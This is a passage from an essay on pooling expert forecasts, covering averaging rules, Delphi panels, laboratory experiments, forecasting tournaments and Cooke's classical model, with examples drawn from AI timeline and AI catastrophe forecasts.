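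The choice of pooling rule is also connected to the choice of scoring rule. Suppose an analyst has one forecast of 10% and another of 50% and doesn't know which to trust. Picking one at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. Reporting the linear pool, 30%, gives 0.49 and 0.09, which is better by 0.04 either way, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the answer with the largest guaranteed improvement is the geometric mean of odds, 25%. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% can receive very different logarithmic scores, but their Brier scores are always close. Analysts who care about differences between tiny probabilities therefore have a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds, and others have a reason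 to prefer the linear pool.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that taking the geometric mean of odds can produce impossible results. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be one-third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. A commenter suggested rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. The essay's author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two, which is the merging problem again.

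The essay's main argument for averaging probabilities is that it is correct if one of the experts has the right model and nobody knows which. It also warns that log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a single unreliable source can move their average by any amount. In the linear pool of five experts, no single expert can move the result by more than 20 percentage points.

The comments under the essay include two examples. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which is obviously too high. In the second, ten people estimate how likely they are to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and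 correctly says one in ten. The numbers are identical in the two cases, so no pooling rule can treat the dissenter correctly in both.

Another commenter defended averaging log odds with a simulation in which each expert observes the same unfolding process at a random moment. Averaging log odds did better because experts who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme answers.

The dispute is therefore partly about what the experts are like. An expert who puts AI catastrophe at 0.1% may have strong evidence or may be overconfident. Experts also seem to disagree largely about which general picture of AI is right, rather than about the details of a shared picture. This makes the linear pool easier to justify here than for forecasts of next month's election. In the five-expert example, someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would value the same percentage reduction in risk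 about four times as highly with the linear pool as with the geometric mean of odds.

### Two ways to average dates

When experts forecast dates, an analyst can average their probability curves vertically, by taking the mean probability for each year, or horizontally, by taking the mean year for each probability. The year in which a curve reaches a given probability is a quantile, so statisticians call the horizontal method quantile averaging.

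Vertical and horizontal averaging can give enormously different results. Suppose two experts forecast the arrival of AGI with normal distributions, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2070, each with a standard deviation of three years. Vertical averaging produces two humps, one around each date, with almost nothing between them. Horizontal averaging produces a single hump around 2050, as narrow as the experts' own. Each expert thinks there is about a 0.04% chance that AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2060. The vertical average gives the same probability, but the horizontal average gives 99.9%.

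*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) proves that the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. In the example, both methods give a mean of 2050, but the standard deviation is 20 years with averaged probabilities and three years with averaged quantiles.

A narrower forecast helps if the experts are all measuring roughly the same thing with some random error, like people reading a thermometer from different angles. Economic forecasts may be close to this. The 2013 paper reports that averaging quantiles beat averaging probabilities on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident and when they were underconfident.

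Evidence from other fields is less favourable to averaging quantiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* compares the methods on data from 49 expert studies. Quantile averages were the most informative, meaning the most concentrated, but their statistical accuracy was worse. In 28 of the studies, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that they were accurate. The Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance, averages their distributions instead, according to TU Delft's course page *Averaging quantiles*.

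The vertical method looks safer for AI timelines. Some AI experts split into camps that rule out each other's answers, which forecasters of next year's inflation seldom do, and horizontal averaging would conceal the split behind a hump at 2050. Vertical averaging also works for people who think AGI may never arrive, because their curves level off below 100%. The horizontal method has no finite year to average once a curve has levelled off. Adamczewski found that even without such answers, a few very late dates dominated the mean year, so that any probability of the event was "essentially infinitely many years away".

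With a median, it doesn't matter whether one combines the experts' probabilities for each year or their years for each probability, because both give the same curve, as Adamczewski notes. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* confirms this under certain conditions, and finds that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated themselves. Those are demanding assumptions for AI. The median can also hide disagreement. If three equally uncertain experts expect AGI around 2030, 2045 and 2070, the median curve is exactly the 2045 expert's curve, and doesn't show that the other two disagree.

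### What happens when everyone moves towards the middle

Suppose five members of a Delphi panel expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100. The organisers show them the median, 2040, without any reasons. Each panellist moves halfway towards it, then halfway again in the next round.

| Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060, 2100 | 2040 | 2053 | 70 years |
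| Second | 2035, 2037.5, 2040, 2050, 2070 | 2040 | 2046.5 | 35 years |
| Third | 2037.5, 2038.75, 2040, 2045, 2055 | 2040 | 2043.25 | 17.5 years |

The panel's disagreement appears to halve after each round, but the panel has learned nothing, since anyone with the first set of answers could have calculated the other two.

The median stays at 2040, while the mean moves towards it because the panellist at 2100 moves furthest. If the rounds continued, the mean would end up at 2040 too. So if an organiser reports the mean in order to give outliers weight, the outliers affect it less with every round. The same happens with the five catastrophe forecasts. If each expert moves halfway to the median of 3%, the linear pool drops from 12.8% to 7.9%, with no new evidence that catastrophe is less likely.

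Gordon and Helmer typically found that the quartile range narrowed to five-eighths of its original width. The range would narrow by the same amount if every panellist moved three-eighths of the way to the median without reading the others' reasons, so persuasion is not needed to explain the convergence in their study.

Convergence of this kind can also mislead an analyst who then extremises, because extremising assumes that experts who agree have partly separate evidence for their conclusion. Panellists who agree because they have seen the same median have no such evidence.

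### DeGroot's model and the people who hold firm

Panellists do not all move by the same amount. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a model in 1974 that allows for this. Dietrich and List cite it among the early work on linear pooling. In the model, each person replaces their answer with a weighted average of everybody's answers, including their own, and keeps the same weights in every round. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, the new answer is

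xᵢ(next) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

where each person's weights add up to 1. As long as everyone keeps some weight on their own answer and everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, the whole group eventually reaches the same answer. That answer is a weighted mean of the first-round answers, so the rounds amount to a linear pool. The panellists' willingness to move determines the weights, whether or not the organisers intended any weighting.

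The weights are easy to find if, in each round, each person keeps a share *s* of their own answer and divides the rest equally among the others. A person's influence on the final answer is then inversely proportional to 1 − *s*, the share they give up. Someone who gives up a tenth has five times as much influence as someone who gives up half.

In a hypothetical panel, three experts expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2100. Each round, every expert moves towards the average of the other two answers. The first two move halfway, and the third moves a tenth of the way. After one round their answers are 2050, 2052.5 and 2093.5. If they carry on, they all converge on about 2081, although the mean of their first answers was about 2057, because the third expert's first answer has five-sevenths of the weight in the final one.

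The same revisions improve the forecast a great deal if AGI arrives around 2100, because the panellist who held firm was right, and make it much worse if AGI arrives in 2035. If all three panellists had given up equal shares, they would have converged on 2057, which the organisers could have calculated from the first questionnaire. In this model, rounds improve on a plain average only if the less accurate panellists move more than the more accurate ones.

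When panel members see only the median forecast and move part of the way towards it, none of them crosses it, so the median stays the same even if a dissenter never moves. If they see the mean instead, a dissenter who refuses to move can pull the others towards their own forecast. This helps if the dissenter knows something the others don't, and does harm if not.

An accurate panellist who holds firm does not improve the group's estimate if everyone else moves towards the wrong number. In the example of the five panellists, suppose the true date is 2060. The panellist who said 2060 stays there, and the others move halfway to the median of 2040. The least accurate move furthest, but the median is still 2040, and the mean falls from 2053 to 2048.5, which is further from the truth. The median can improve only if the middle panellist moves or somebody crosses from one side of it to the other,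 and a summary of the numbers gives nobody a reason to do either. A good argument might give them a reason. If the panellist at 2040 reads the case for 2060 and changes their answer to 2058, the median becomes 2058.

Rounds of revision help when the less accurate panellists move more than the accurate ones, and move towards them. This could happen if people who know more are less willing to change their answers, or if those who are wrong recognise a better argument when they read it. But it might not, since some people hold firm out of confidence or pride. Laboratory experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can use them to check who moves.

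## Laboratory experiments on Delphi and other group methods

In 1968 a team at RAND ran a series of experiments to test whether the Delphi method makes groups more accurate. The participants were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people. Dalkey (1969) explains in *The Delphi Method* that the team wanted questions whose answers the students did not know but could estimate, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. Researchers call these almanac questions, because anyone can look up the answers afterwards.

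### The RAND results

Between rounds, the students usually saw only the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Dalkey compared the group's median before and after this feedback on 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When it changed, it improved 64% of the time, which is very unlikely to be luck. No group's median got worse on more questions than it improved on. But the gains in accuracy were small, and much less marked than the convergence of the students' answers.

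The team also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. During discussion, the groups followed a set procedure of listing what they knew, trying several ways of reaching an answer, and then seeking a consensus. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion answer was closer on the other seven. With so few questions, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

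In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, again after seeing the group's median and quartiles, and a third time after discussing the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

The clearest early result in Delphi's favour came from forecasts rather than almanac questions. Robert Campbell randomly divided each of two graduate seminars in business forecasting into a Delphi group and a group that could work however it liked. The groups forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966 (Brown 1968, *Delphi Process*). According to Dalkey, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 series and less accurate on two. Campbell then asked the groups to discuss some of the series face to face. The Delphi groups' answers got worse in seven cases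 out of nine, while the other groups' answers improved in six out of nine. Discussion may harm good estimates and help poor ones, but nine cases on each side are too few to tell.

### Counting later studies

By the end of the twentieth century, researchers had run enough experiments to tally the results. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) sorted the experiments by whether Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate answers, and whether it was more accurate than an ordinary meeting.

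| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain average | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| A meeting | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

One other comparison with meetings gave different results for different tasks. The count of 12 studies to two overstates the case against plain averages. Only five of the 12 reported a statistically significant gain, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. The other seven found that Delphi was better more often than not, better by an amount that could be due to chance, or better only in some conditions. The count also doesn't show how large each gain was. Rowe and Wright warn that the differences are not always large and may not justify the time and cost of running a panel.

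Delphi's record against meetings depends on which studies are counted. Graefe and Armstrong, whose own experiment is described next, excluded two studies that did not measure the accuracy of numerical estimates, which reduced Delphi's record to three wins, one loss and two ties.

Fred Woudenberg's earlier review, from 1991, was less favourable. He found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and attributed most of its consensus to pressure to conform. Graefe and Armstrong read the same review as finding that Delphi had a slight advantage over unstructured meetings. The two accounts are compatible if the advantage is too small and irregular to count as established.

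Most of these studies compared Delphi with one or two alternatives. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested four methods on the same task. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, mostly with four to six members. The nominal groups followed the estimate-talk-estimate procedure, with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. The Delphi groups also had two rounds, and members saw everyone's estimates and comments as well as the averages. All groups answered ten almanac questions whose answers were percentages. For one question, they estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

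Delphi had the smallest average error, at 5.6 percentage points, followed by nominal groups at 5.9, prediction markets at 7.1 and meetings at 7.2. These differences were not statistically significant. Only Delphi did significantly better than the average of its members' first estimates, and the gain was modest. The markets were significantly worse than meetings on three questions and better on none, perhaps because traders could not explain why they were buying or selling.

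The experiment probably overstated how well meetings perform. The students had no bosses present and no reputations at stake, so they had little reason to defer to others or stay silent. Graefe and Armstrong would expect meetings to do worse in a real organisation, and structured methods to help more when members have different information to share, which these students mostly did not.

The students liked nominal groups best and markets least. Members of Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in the result. Members of meetings reported little disagreement and the least confidence. Ranking the methods by how harmonious they felt would therefore have put Delphi last, although it had the smallest error.

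### Repetition, statistics and reasons

In 1967, Dalkey suspected that some of the change in people's answers between rounds came from rethinking the question. Researchers can test this by asking some people to answer again without showing them any feedback from the earlier round.

RAND tested the effect of feedback on its own staff in 1964. One group answered four questionnaires with feedback, and a control group answered two without it. Brown reports that answers converged in both groups, but more sharply in the group with feedback. However, she found that the feedback group's median was no more accurate than the median of the control group's second answers.

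Dalkey's two experiments on the same point favoured feedback. In one, a group that reconsidered 20 questions a day later without feedback improved on nine and got worse on nine, while a group with feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. In the other, a group that reconsidered half an hour later without feedback improved on four and got worse on seven. After seeing the median and quartiles, the same group improved on nine and got worse on five. Dalkey concluded that rethinking alone does not help. His evidence is weak, because the differences amount to a few questions out of 20, and the no-feedback group in the first experiment gained nothing when it later received feedback.

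However, Rowe and Wright cite two later experiments with control groups, both from the 1980s, which suggest that feedback is unnecessary or even harmful. They attribute this to the feedback usually being just a mean or median, without any reasons.

Rowe and Wright (1996) tested this explanation by dividing people making forecasts into three conditions. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the group's averages, and some saw other members' reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. People in the other two conditions made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy.

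Dalkey had found no such benefit. In his test, students whose answers lay outside the quartiles had to give their reasons, and the organisers circulated a summary with the next set of statistics. This group improved no more than one that saw only the statistics. One obvious difference is that his students saw the median beside the reasons, which may have distracted them from the arguments. The students also had little to explain. Dalkey pointed out that the organisers never supplied any hard information, and he was not surprised that "piling opinion on opinion" helped little.

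Rowe and Wright still recommend circulating an average with reasons from every panellist, including those near the middle, because people can reach the same number by different routes. They call this advice tentative. Nobody had directly compared it with the classical practice of asking only the outliers to explain their answers.

Panellists' own accounts suggest that repetition and feedback both matter. In *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020), participants in medical Delphi surveys explained why they had changed their scores. Important reasons included having time to reflect and seeing the question from other people's point of view, which the feedback helped them do. Because these surveys aimed at consensus and had no correct answers, they don't show whether the changes were improvements.

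### Towards the truth or towards the majority

Dalkey compared how far each student moved with the distance from their first answer to the group's median and to the truth. The distance to the median mattered much more. Students further from the median were more likely to change their answers, and changed them by more. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved somewhat more.

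This smaller effect explains part of the improvement. Students who kept their first answers were generally more accurate than those who changed them, which is the condition under which DeGroot's model predicts a gain. Rowe and Wright found the same pattern in their 1996 experiment, where the less accurate panellists changed their forecasts more. On average, outliers who moved toward the median were right to do so. But students who were far from the median and correct felt the same strong pull, so correct minority views could disappear too.

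Dalkey also found that agreement indicated accuracy before any feedback, when the average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread of the answers. Feedback made the spread much narrower, but the error did not fall in proportion, so a group with a given spread was further from the truth than a first-round group with the same spread. He concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". An organiser who wants to know how uncertain a panel is should therefore look at the first-round spread as well as the final one.

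He suggested weakening the pull by telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, for instance higher than 80% of the others. They would know that their answer was unusual but would have no number to move to.

*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examines whether majority influence, expertise and confidence affect who changes their mind. Confidence could help a group only if it made the more knowledgeable people hold firm, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright reviewed, confident panellists changed their answers less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link in their own work. Several studies found that people's ratings of their own expertise did not match their accuracy.

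Anonymity does not remove these influences. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed research in social psychology and identified pressures towards consensus that remain under anonymity. For example, panellists may treat another member's stated confidence as a sign of status and follow that member because they mistake confidence for knowledge. In a history of the method, Dayé (2018) questions whether convergence over the rounds of a typical modern Delphi should count as consensus.

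People do not always follow a majority. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people recruited online to answer yes or no to ten questions about events in the near future. Each participant then saw between 6 and 18 answers from other people, with reasons, and could revise their own. Two-thirds of the answers they saw disagreed with their own, but participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve overall. Neither larger groups nor more varied reasons helped.

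The design explains some of this. The researchers always set the majority against the participant, so its size carried no information about the truth, and only the written arguments could help participants find the right answer. In a real panel, a two-to-one majority would often be some evidence for its answer. Participants also had to choose between yes and no, so unlike Dalkey's students, they could not move part of the way. Still, everyone saw written arguments for the opposite answer, and these did not reliably change the minds of those who were wrong.

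Researchers who study crowds have similarly disagreed about whether people should see each other's answers. In a Swiss experiment published in 2011 by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, students in groups of 12 answered factual questions five times each. Those who saw other members' estimates converged and became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds by removing the diversity that lets individual errors cancel out.

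Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more favourable result in 2017, from larger groups who worked online. When each person saw the average answer of a few others and everyone had the same number of connections, the group's mean moved towards the truth, because people with less accurate first answers revised them more. When one person was connected to everyone, the mean moved towards that person's answer, which could make it more or less accurate.

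In both experiments, people who saw each other's answers converged. The results differed on whether the group's central estimate became more accurate, and the later experiment suggests that this depends on who has influence. A Delphi panel that shows everyone the same median gives no member extra influence, but an organiser who circulates one eloquent panellist's argument to everyone may give that panellist more.

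### Sackman's critique and the replies

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the procedure with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected that organisers chose experts unsystematically, asked vague questions, accepted snap answers to complex ones, and presented the combined opinions as if they were scientific predictions. The experts' answers, he said, were often indistinguishable from those of laymen. In his view, the feedback produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it.

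Sackman acknowledged that he had not read all the applications of Delphi, and he wrote that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. This matters because an organisation that gives up Delphi must use something else, perhaps a committee, which may be worse.

In 1975 a journal devoted an entire issue to responses to a critique of Delphi. Helmer, one of the method's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. Peter Goldschmidt conceded that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that bad applications do not discredit the method. Joseph Coates defended Delphi as a last resort when no better method exists, and thought it was more useful for raising issues than for producing reliable numbers.

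Goldschmidt's reply is fair, but Delphi's supporters still bear the burden of proof, because a method that most people run badly is of limited use. Coates defends Delphi but gives up the claim that matters most for a forecast. If a panel is valuable only for the issues it raises, nobody should quote its median date as the best available estimate.

Later experiments have partly provided the validation Sackman demanded, since Delphi has usually matched or beaten the alternatives in controlled tests. His charge of group suggestion has held up better. Dalkey had already found that the group median influenced people's answers much more strongly than the true answer did. Rowe and Wright accept much of the criticism of early experiments, but add that many laboratory versions barely count as Delphi because they use students as participants, ask trivial questions and don't have participants share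 their reasons. They argue that such versions are a poor test of the method.

### What almanac questions can show about AI

Experiments with students can show how people behave when they see a group's answers, and nothing suggests that AI researchers are unaffected by seeing the group's median. The experiments also confirm that estimates can converge more than their accuracy improves, so a narrower range of AGI dates after three rounds does not show that the panel has learned anything.

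These experiments cannot show whether a Delphi panel would improve a forecast of AGI, or by how much. An almanac question has a known answer, and different members of the group usually know different facts that bear on it. One student may know roughly how many people lived in Africa in 1965, and another how rare telephones were in poor countries. Feedback helps if it combines what they know. Members of an AI panel can pool their knowledge of current systems, but nobody has observed the obstacles that remain. The members may also all share a mistaken assumption, which more rounds would not reveal. Dalkey's groups had larger errors than random variation between students could explain, so they shared some bias even on these simple questions.

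The finding that accurate people hold firm is equally hard to apply to AI experts. A student who keeps an answer about telephones may remember a relevant fact, whereas an AI researcher may keep a forecast of 2030 because they have defended that date in public for years. Rowe and Wright expect experts to resist changing their estimates unless they can see the value of the feedback, so a panel of experts may converge less than a panel of students. That would preserve minority views without showing which of them are well founded.

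Some results suggest that experts gain more from Delphi than novices do. In a 1971 study that Rowe and Wright describe, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields, and less accurate on questions outside them. A panel of AI researchers could therefore improve on questions about how language models work but get worse on questions about how quickly companies replace their staff. A 1984 experiment found that rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. If this held for AI, Delphi would be more useful for timelines than for the probability of catastrophe, but the finding comes from a single experiment.

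Dalkey's students did best with about 30 seconds per question, and worse with one or two minutes. He warned that this result did not show how long experts should spend estimating the date of a major technological development.

Experiments that used forecasts are more relevant to AI timelines and risks, but their results conflict. Campbell's Delphi groups were clearly more accurate than the comparison groups at forecasting economic series one quarter ahead. In Klaus Brockhoff's 1975 study, Delphi was more accurate than meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although Rowe and Wright note that the forecasts may have been harder. Experiments with small groups and a few dozen questions cannot show which result is typical. That would require many forecasts of real events from people who have months to update them.

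## Methods scored against known outcomes

Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded a forecasting tournament. Five university groups recruited forecasters, asked them the same questions about world events, and competed to produce the most accurate pooled probabilities. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments during the tournament to test which of its methods worked.

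### Training, teams and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to nine conditions, which combined three levels of training with three ways of working. Some forecasters had no training, and the others had about 45 minutes of training in either thinking through scenarios or reasoning about probabilities, for instance by checking how often similar events had happened. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, and some worked in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

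In the second year, the project took 60 of the most accurate forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams of 12. The tournament's Brier score added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so on yes-or-no questions it was twice the score used above. Someone who always said 50% would get 0.50. The table shows forecasters' average individual scores in the second year, for forecasts made at different points while a question was open.

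| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people working alone scored 8% lower (better) than untrained people working alone. Untrained team members scored 18% lower, and trained team members 28% lower. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of the tournament's four years.

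Superforecasters' error scores were about a third lower than those of trained teams, but the cause is hard to isolate. The project chose them for their accuracy, then gave them a flattering title and talented teammates. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Reacting quickly to news cannot be the whole explanation, because they were already well ahead in the first week. Luck is also unlikely to explain the gap, since lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two successive years.

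The first year also provides evidence about feedback. Some forecasters saw only other people's numbers, much like a Delphi panel that receives only statistics, while team members could also read reasons. Among people with probability training, the average score in the middle two weeks was 0.36 for those working alone, 0.34 for those who saw the numbers, and 0.30 for those in teams. This fits Rowe and Wright's view that reasons help more than averages do. But these are individual scores, and people can improve their own forecasts by moving towards the crowd without improving the crowd's average.

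Even the best methods did badly on some questions. One was whether government forces would be involved in a fatal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. It would have been unfair to call a forecaster who insisted on 60% foolish before that day or brilliant after it.

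### What weighting and extremising added

The project's best pooling formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to accurate forecasters, and then extremised the result, moving it further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the last step helps. First, someone who ought to say 99% can be too high by only one point but too low by many, so errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%. Second, each forecaster has only part of the group's information, and sensible ones give less extreme forecasts because they know this.

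Baron and colleagues tested extremising on 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasts combined | Best exponent | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of self-rated experts | 2.43 | 21% |
| Median of self-rated experts | 1.78 | 9% |
| Mean of the others | 3.08 | 29% |
| Median of the others | 2.34 | 17% |

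With an exponent of 3.08, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 93%. The experts' forecasts needed less extremising, presumably because the experts were less cautious. The non-experts' mean was less accurate than the experts' before extremising, but slightly more accurate afterwards.

These gains are probably too optimistic, because Baron and colleagues measured them on the same questions they used to choose each exponent. Other tests also favoured extremising, though. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) adjusted each person's forecasts for systematic over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log odds. The combined forecasts had a Brier score 26.7% better than a simple average's and were more accurate on 86% of the questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used a formula with only one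 adjustable number, to reduce the risk of fitting past data too closely. Tests on geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 people again favoured extremising.

The essay *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that analysts are free to choose the exponent, so one that worked well on past questions may not suit new ones. Extremizing can also move the average in the wrong direction. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* describes a method that starts from the base rate instead of 50%. On several public data sets, this method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so more often when forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

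### Markets against polls

In the same tournament, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls, and compared the two on 261 events. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that market prices were more accurate than a simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But when the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and adjusted the result for miscalibration, team polls beat the markets. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the comparison left out the superforecasters, so they cannot explain the polls' success.

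The markets in that experiment matched buyers with sellers, which works poorly when few people trade. An alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price by a formula. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs in an experiment with over 1,300 people and found that the automated version was more accurate, especially on questions with little trading. It then compared automated markets with team polls on 136 questions from the tournament's last season. The table gives the Brier scores of the pooled forecasts, again on the scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.50.

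| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Automated market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The polls' small lead was not statistically significant. Superforecasters did about 21% better than the ordinary crowds, which were more than three times as large. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts did 15% better than the full formula applied to the ordinary teams. This implies that the formula improved the superforecasters' plain average by only about a tenth, so the choice of people mattered more than the formula. The comparison between the superforecasters' market and poll scores is less reliable because they were not randomly divided between the two.

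In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, because the prices did not reflect everything people knew.

In the tournament's ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one, and in the superforecaster teams about 13 times. A dissenter with an excellent record could therefore outweigh a dozen colleagues. In earlier research by Tetlock, which Atanasov and colleagues cite, education, experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with accuracy, so professional standing would have been a poor substitute for a record. Choosing the members of an AI panel for their eminence may therefore do little to make its forecasts more accurate.

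Penn Today reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%. The intelligence analysts made their forecasts in an internal prediction market, so the gap may be partly due to how the forecasts were combined.

### Cooke's classical model

The Good Judgment Project needed many resolved questions to learn which forecasters to trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, is a form of performance weighting that needs only a short test to set experts' weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and list other uses in public health, aviation safety and earthquake engineering.

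The analyst first prepares about ten calibration questions, sometimes called seed questions. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, say these should come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each calibration question and each question of real interest, the expert usually gives a median, a value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a value that it has a 95% chance of falling below.

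These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these ideal proportions p₁ to p₄ and the observed ones s₁ to s₄. The analyst measures the mismatch as

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

and multiplies it by twice the number of questions. For a well-calibrated expert, the result approximately follows a standard statistical distribution, chi-squared with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

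A well-calibrated expert should expect one answer in ten to fall outside their 5%–95% range. The table shows how quickly the score drops as the number of misses increases on a ten-question test. It assumes that the misses are split evenly above and below the range, and the other answers evenly around the median.

| Misses out of ten | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

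An expert could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower than a broad reference distribution. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the two scores combine into an overall score that determines each expert's weight. In the standard version, the analyst multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst usually chooses the cut-off at which the pooled forecast itself scores best on the calibration questions, then uses the resulting weights to combine the experts' distributions in a linear pool.

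Suppose one member of a ten-person panel misses twice, and the other nine miss six times each because their ranges are too narrow. Their narrow ranges give them information scores twice as high as the first expert's. The first expert still gets about 96% of the weight, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. A calibration cut-off of 0.05 would raise this to 100%, so the panel's forecast would be the same as the first expert's.

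Exclusion on this scale is plausible, since Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that less than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The model therefore keeps a minority view when its holder scores well, however much the rest of the panel disagrees, and can eliminate a majority view. It can also eliminate a dissenter who has good reasons on the main question but gave careless ranges on the test.

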